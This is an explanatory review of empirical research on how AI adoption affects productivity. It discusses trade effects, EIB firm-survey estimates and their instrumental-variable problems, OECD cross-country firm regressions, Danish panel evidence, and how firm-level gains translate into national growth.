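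Cheaper imports from countries that adopt AI account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and for more than half in some Latin American countries. In Latvia, Greece, Mexico and Colombia, they add roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points to income, apparently over the whole ten years. A regression on national adoption would miss the gains in these low-adoption countries.

A country that adopts no AI would keep very little of this gain. When Filippucci and colleagues model one country at a time going without AI while all the others adopt it, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year, or about 0.3% in income after a decade. Its imports become cheaper, but its exporters lose sales to foreign firms whose costs have fallen, which nearly cancels the benefit.

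The model uses trade flows from 2019, holds employment constant and leaves out any reduction in trade costs from AI, for instance through better translation. Its adoption figures for Latin America are estimates, not survey results.

In a separate calculation, Filippucci and colleagues allow firms to learn about AI from foreign suppliers that use it. When they assume considerably stronger learning than earlier studies of innovation found, productivity gains rise by 30% to 40% in several Central and Eastern European countries and triple in some Latin American ones. In a panel, this learning would appear as higher adoption in the importing country, so the country constants would remove only the part that raises adoption equally in all its industries.

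## Firm-level data pooled across countries

Data on individual firms allow a more direct test than industry averages, because researchers can compare AI adopters with other firms in the same country and sector. One study used a single survey covering the EU and the US, and another applied the same code to official surveys from 15 countries.

### The EIB survey and its question

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, has surveyed firms about their investment every year since 2016. The survey covers about 12,000 firms in the 27 EU countries and, since 2019, about 800 in the US. It leaves out financial companies and firms with fewer than five employees. The owner, chief executive or finance director usually answers it.

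Since 2019 interviewers have asked firms how far they use "big data analytics and artificial intelligence". A firm can answer that it does not use them, that it uses them in parts of the business, or that the entire business revolves around them. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) counts both of the last two answers as adoption. The survey's definition includes machine learning and neural networks, but also "algorithms" and robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks. A retailer that analyses its loyalty-card data with ordinary statistics could truthfully answer that it uses them in parts of the business.

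The wording of the EIB survey produces high adoption rates of 22% in Romania, 34% in the US and 52% in Sweden. The EU enterprise survey found 5.2% in Romania and just over 35% in Sweden in 2025. Part of the difference arises because the EIB weights firms by value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), which gives large firms more influence. Counting big data analysis as adoption probably also raises the EIB's rates. In the 15 countries that Calvino and colleagues studied, 4% to 10% of firms used AI, but about 25% used big data analysis, so many of the EIB's adopters may use no AI at all.

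Sweden's AI adoption rate is about 30 percentage points higher than Romania's in both surveys, but it is 2.4 times Romania's in the EIB data and about seven times in the EU enterprise survey. The results of a regression in logarithms would therefore depend heavily on the choice of survey.

The two surveys also show adoption growing at different times. In EU countries with less developed financial markets, the EIB rate rose from 17% in 2021 to 27% in 2022 and then stayed flat until 2024. In the EU enterprise survey, the rate for the EU as a whole barely grew between 2021 and 2023 and then rose sharply in 2024. EIB (2025) recalculated the weights behind its published rates for 2023 to 2025 but not for earlier years.

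The EIB now reports generative AI separately. According to EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025), 37% of EU firms and 36% of US firms used it. For the next survey round, EIB (2026) planned to interview about 14,300 firms by telephone from March to June 2026 and to add the Western Balkans.

### Comparing adopters with other firms

Aldasoro and colleagues combined the survey rounds from 2019 to 2024 with company accounts from Orbis, a commercial database. For firm *i* in year *t*, they estimated

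$$\ln p_{it} = \beta A_{it} + \theta X_{i,t-1} + \nu_{age} + \phi_{size} + \mu_{cst} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *p* is turnover per employee, and *A* is 1 for adopters and 0 for other firms. *X* contains the previous year's investment, profitability, debt and total assets. The regression has a constant for each age group and size class, and another for each combination of country, sector and year (μ). It therefore compares firms in the same country and sector in the same year, so the gap between Sweden and Romania, for example, does not affect the result.

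Without the controls in *X*, β is 0.162, so adopters have about 18% higher turnover per employee. With the controls, β falls to 0.028, so most of the original gap reflects other differences between adopters and non-adopters, although the sample also shrinks from 53,730 to 35,648 observations because many firms lack complete accounts.

AI adopters differ from non-adopters in ways that company accounts do not show. About 71% have a formal system for comparing the firm's performance with targets, against 46% of non-adopters, and they are more likely to have introduced new products or processes (49% against 37%).

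### Using US firms as stand-ins

To remove the influence of such differences, Aldasoro and colleagues replaced each EU firm's own answer about AI with the answers of similar US firms. They first grouped firms by sector and size class. Within each group, they described every firm by four traits:

- investment per employee
- whether it had issued bonds or shares
- whether it had introduced something new
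- whether it had a formal monitoring system

The researchers condensed these traits into a single score and matched each EU firm with the five US firms whose scores were closest. They counted the EU firm as an adopter if at least three of the five used AI, whether or not it used AI itself.

The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome, in logarithms | Own AI use, no controls | Own AI use, with controls | US-matched AI use, no controls | US-matched AI use, with controls |
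|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover per employee | 0.162 (0.011) | 0.028 (0.011) | 0.156 (0.030) | 0.041 (0.019) |
| Employment | 0.125 (0.006) | 0.079 (0.006) | 0.053 (0.010) | −0.012 (0.010) |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI raises labour productivity by 4% and does not reduce employment. They mark the productivity estimate of 0.041 as significant at the 1% level, but it is 2.2 times its standard error, so it is significant only at the 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 8%.

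The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the standard error covers only chance in the choice of US firms. To calculate it, Aldasoro and colleagues redrew the US firms at random 500 times and repeated the matching, but kept the EU firms fixed. A conventional standard error, which takes the matches as given and allows for chance among the EU firms, is 0.015. The two combined could be as large as 0.024, and the estimate would then no longer be significant at the 5% level.

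### Is the 4% an effect of AI?

Aldasoro and colleagues describe their method as an instrumental-variable strategy and their result as the first causal evidence for European firms. But they use the US-matched value in place of the firm's own AI use, and omit the usual step of dividing the instrument's effect on productivity by its effect on adoption. Their estimate of 0.041 is therefore the productivity gap between EU firms whose US counterparts mostly use AI and EU firms whose counterparts mostly don't.

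The missing division would make the estimate much larger. In the same data, an EU firm that innovates and has a monitoring system is about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm with neither. If all firms with a matched value of 1 had both traits and all the others had neither, the two-stage estimate would be 0.041/0.17, or 0.24, a productivity gain of about 27%. The other two traits could reduce this figure somewhat, but it would still be hard to believe. The matched value therefore probably reflects something besides AI.

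The most likely explanation is that the four traits raise productivity directly, which would make the matched value an invalid instrument. Aldasoro and colleagues themselves cite research on financial capacity, innovation and management quality as "determinants of both AI adoption and productivity outcomes". The controls cover fixed-asset growth but not innovation, monitoring systems, or bond and share issuance.

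This could produce the whole result even if AI has no effect. Suppose firms with a monitoring system are 10% more productive because their managers are better. If such firms are 40 percentage points more common among those with a matched value of 1, the regression gives a coefficient of about 0.04.

The US data add less outside information than they seem to. Aldasoro and colleagues modelled their method on the Rajan–Zingales design, in which the US measure describes a whole industry. Their method instead uses each EU firm's own traits to select the US firms that stand in for it. Two EU firms of the same size in the same country, sector and year are matched from the same, or nearly the same, pool of US firms, so their matched values can differ only because their own investment, financing, innovation or management differs.

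This also undermines one of the supporting tests. Firms with a matched value of 1 are 7.8 points more likely to have introduced something new, compared with 3.5 points for firms that report using AI themselves. Aldasoro and colleagues take this as further support for a benefit from AI, but innovation is one of the traits used to match firms, so the matched value and innovation are related by construction.

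In defence of the method, they show that the matched US firms closely resemble the EU firms. Investment per employee was 8.2% higher in the US before matching and 0.8% higher afterwards, and the gaps in the other traits shrank by similar proportions. The result also survives several changes to the method:

- With three or seven US firms per match instead of five, the main results hold.
- With different combinations of country, sector and year constants, the estimate ranges from 0.033 to 0.076, and it is close to 0.04 whenever the regression accounts for both country and sector.
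- With value added per employee instead of turnover, the estimate is 0.034, significant only at the 10% level.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on a technical choice. None tests whether the four traits affect productivity directly, because every version builds the matched value from the same traits. Good balance makes the problem harder to see, since it means the match reproduces the EU firm's traits accurately. A more useful test would add the four traits to the regression as controls, though the estimate would probably become much less precise because little variation in the matched value would remain.

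The number of US firms is also small. About 3,000 US observations have all four traits, and they are used to assign a status to some 30,000 EU observations. Each EU observation is matched to five US ones, so a US answer helps determine the status of about 50 EU observations on average, and one misreported answer can affect many firms.

The data are also a pooled cross-section, not a panel of firms. Each year's answers enter as separate observations, without a constant for each firm, so the regression can't show whether a firm became more productive after it adopted AI. A firm that was already 4% ahead of its rivals in 2015 would affect the estimate the same way as one that gained 4% from AI.

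### Employment and capital

The employment estimate of −0.012 would be consistent with anything from a 3% reduction to a 1% increase. It can also miss employment growth, because the regression includes a constant for each size class, and size classes depend on the number of employees. If AI helps a firm grow from 45 to 55 employees, the firm moves from the small class to the medium one, and the size constants absorb much of its growth.

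Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker) because output per worker rises while employment does not fall. But the same pattern would appear if firms used their existing capital and staff better, which would raise total factor productivity instead. Their data show little sign of extra capital, since fixed assets grew by 13% a year on average among both adopters and non-adopters, and the main regression controls for total assets.

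Gains also seem to depend on firm size. The matched estimate is 0.079 for firms with at least 250 employees and 0.040 for those with 50 to 249. For smaller firms it is slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated benefit of AI is also larger for firms that spend more on skills and data, by about 6 percentage points for an extra 1% of total assets spent on training and about 2.4 points for an extra 1% spent on software and data. For a firm with €10 million in assets, 1% is €100,000 in a single year, which is a lot to spend on training.

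### The same program in each country's data

Statistical offices usually forbid researchers to take firms' answers out of the country, so the OECD writes one statistical program and sends it to experts in each country who have access to the data. The experts run it on their official survey and return only the results, such as averages and regression coefficients. Every country's estimate therefore comes from the same regression, but the questionnaires differ.

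In *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, Calvino and Fontanelli (2023) used this method in 11 countries with data from about 2016 to 2020. Calvino and colleagues extended it to 15 countries and to surveys from 2017 to 2023. Both studies use turnover per employee and, where the data allow, compare firms of the same size class and age group in the same detailed industry.

In the 2023 study, AI users were significantly more productive in six of the nine countries with productivity results, counting Germany, where the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When the study added controls for complementary assets, including fast broadband, specialist IT staff, IT training and the number of other digital tools in use, the advantage remained significant only in Belgium and Denmark.

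Calvino and colleagues found similar results. Before these controls, AI users had a significant advantage in ten of 14 countries, ranging from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. With the controls, the advantage remained significant only in Belgium and Italy. It was no longer significant in Denmark, partly because the Danish sample with the extra controls has only 4,001 observations.

The table shows the eight countries with a significant advantage for AI and results for both AI and big data analysis. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

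| Country | AI, basic controls | AI, with skills and digital tools | Big data, basic controls | Big data, with skills and digital tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.310* | 0.201* | 0.259* | 0.192* |
| Denmark | 0.115* | 0.024 | 0.067* | 0.051 |
| France | 0.077* | 0.004 | 0.050* | 0.013 |
| Germany | 0.079* | 0.029 | 0.260* | 0.228* |
| Italy | 0.159* | 0.070* | 0.099* | 0.052 |
| Korea | 0.176* | 0.016 | 0.277* | 0.208* |
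| Netherlands | 0.165* | 0.014 | 0.136* | 0.069* |
| Portugal | 0.197* | 0.074 | 0.123* | 0.030 |

The advantage of big data users is more robust, and it remains large in Belgium, Germany and Korea. The EIB survey combines AI and big data in one question, so a 4% effect for "AI adopters" in those data could come mostly from firms that analyse large datasets without AI.

Most of the OECD's single-country estimates are too imprecise to detect an effect of a few per cent, so they don't show that AI users have no advantage. Averaging the coefficients of all 14 countries, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives 0.14 with the basic controls and 0.03 with the extra ones. The 95% confidence interval for the second average runs from about 0.7% to 5%. Without Belgium, that average is 0.023, just short of significance.

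These averages are close to the EIB results for firms' own AI use, which fall from 0.162 to 0.028. Because the two studies use different surveys and controls, their agreement makes it more credible that AI users are about 3% more productive than otherwise similar firms. The agreement does not show that AI causes the difference, because both studies compare firms that chose AI with firms that did not. Calvino and colleagues warn against a causal reading.

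The controls could also remove part of AI's own effect. In the Netherlands, a firm that uses all the other digital tools in the survey has about 86% higher turnover per employee than one that uses none, so controlling for these tools strongly affects the estimate for AI. If a firm bought cloud computing in order to run AI, part of AI's benefit would be counted as a benefit of the cloud. The control is appropriate if the firm already had the cloud, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases with a single survey.

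The estimates may omit other firm traits. In the UK survey, firms where more than 80% of managers hold a recognised management qualification are 50% more productive than firms where none do. With differences this large, an omitted trait could easily produce a 3% advantage for AI users, although in the UK itself AI users have no significant advantage with or without a control for managers' qualifications.

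The surveys also differ between countries. Japan's asks only about machine learning, Korea's leaves out most firms with fewer than 50 employees, and Germany's covers innovation rather than IT use. Most of the data predate the widespread use of generative AI.

### Following firms over time in Denmark

Calvino and colleagues also summarise forthcoming work by Frederic Warzynski, who linked the 2017–2021 Danish surveys to company accounts and employee records. Value added per worker grew 3.7% more over two years among early adopters than among other firms. A separate estimate of AI's direct contribution, which accounts for capital and for technical and other staff, is about 3% of value added.

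Comparing growth gives better evidence than comparing levels, because a firm that has always been ahead of its rivals does not necessarily grow faster. But the adopters were already larger and more productive before they adopted AI, and they had been hiring more technical staff. If that hiring was part of a wider expansion, they might have grown faster anyway. Denmark is also unusual in having one of the highest adoption rates in Europe.

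### Why industry estimates are larger

A firm-level gain of 4% is far too small to produce the slopes that Bick and colleagues found across European industries. Even allowing for adopters' larger size, the slopes for 2019–24 imply a gain of roughly 12% to 29% per adopter, three to seven times as much.

Misclassification can raise industry slopes and lower firm-level slopes, but the error rates would have to be very high to explain a gap this large. Benefits that spread from adopters to other firms in the same industry could explain part of the gap, because the constants for each country, sector and year remove those benefits from the firm regressions. The simplest explanation is that industries with more AI adoption also grew faster for other reasons.

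### From one firm's gain to national growth

The national productivity gain is roughly the gain per adopter times the increase in the share of output that adopters produce. If this share rises by 20 percentage points and each adopter gains 4%, national productivity rises by 0.8%. This is a one-off increase in the level, so spread over five years it adds about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth. The confidence interval for the gain per adopter, 0.4% to 8%, implies a national gain of about 0.1% to 1.6%.

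EIB economists have similarly extended firm-level results to the whole economy. The EIB attributes about 12% of the increase in EU firms' productivity since 2019 to AI adoption. If productivity rose by 4% over that period, AI would have added about 0.5%. A 4% gain per adopter would give the same result if adopters' share of output grew by 12 percentage points. The claim therefore depends on AI adoption having caused the firm-level gain.

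Aldasoro and colleagues say their 4% productivity gain is consistent with forecasts that AI will add 0.3 or 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, though they acknowledge that the comparison is not straightforward. If AI added 0.3 points a year for ten years, productivity would rise by about 3%. With a 4% gain for each adopter, that would require adopters' share of output to grow by about 75 percentage points. At 0.7 points a year, the rise would be about 7%, more than a 4% gain could produce even if every firm adopted AI.

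*AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect of AI in 31 European countries for the IMF. It predicts that total factor productivity will rise by about 1% over five years, with larger gains in richer countries. This more modest forecast fits better with a gain of 4% per adopter, since adopters' share of output would have to grow by 25 percentage points to produce it.

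The calculation also assumes that adopters do not gain at the expense of their rivals. Suppose an industry has 100 identical firms and fixed total sales, and half of them adopt AI. If the adopters' sales rise by 2% and the other firms' sales fall by 2%, with no change in staff, a firm-level regression shows a gain of 4%, although the industry sells no more. Turnover per employee is especially prone to this error. It also rises when a firm outsources work that its own staff used to do, even if the economy produces nothing extra.

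Other effects work in the opposite direction. Comparisons between firms miss the gains to customers who buy cheaper or better products from adopters. National productivity can also rise without any firm becoming more productive, when workers move from less productive firms to more productive ones. The effect also depends on which firms adopt, so two countries with the same rise in adoption could see quite different growth. On the EIB estimates, a 20-point rise in adoption among large firms would raise their combined productivity by about 1.6%, but the same rise among firms with fewer than 50 employees might add nothing.
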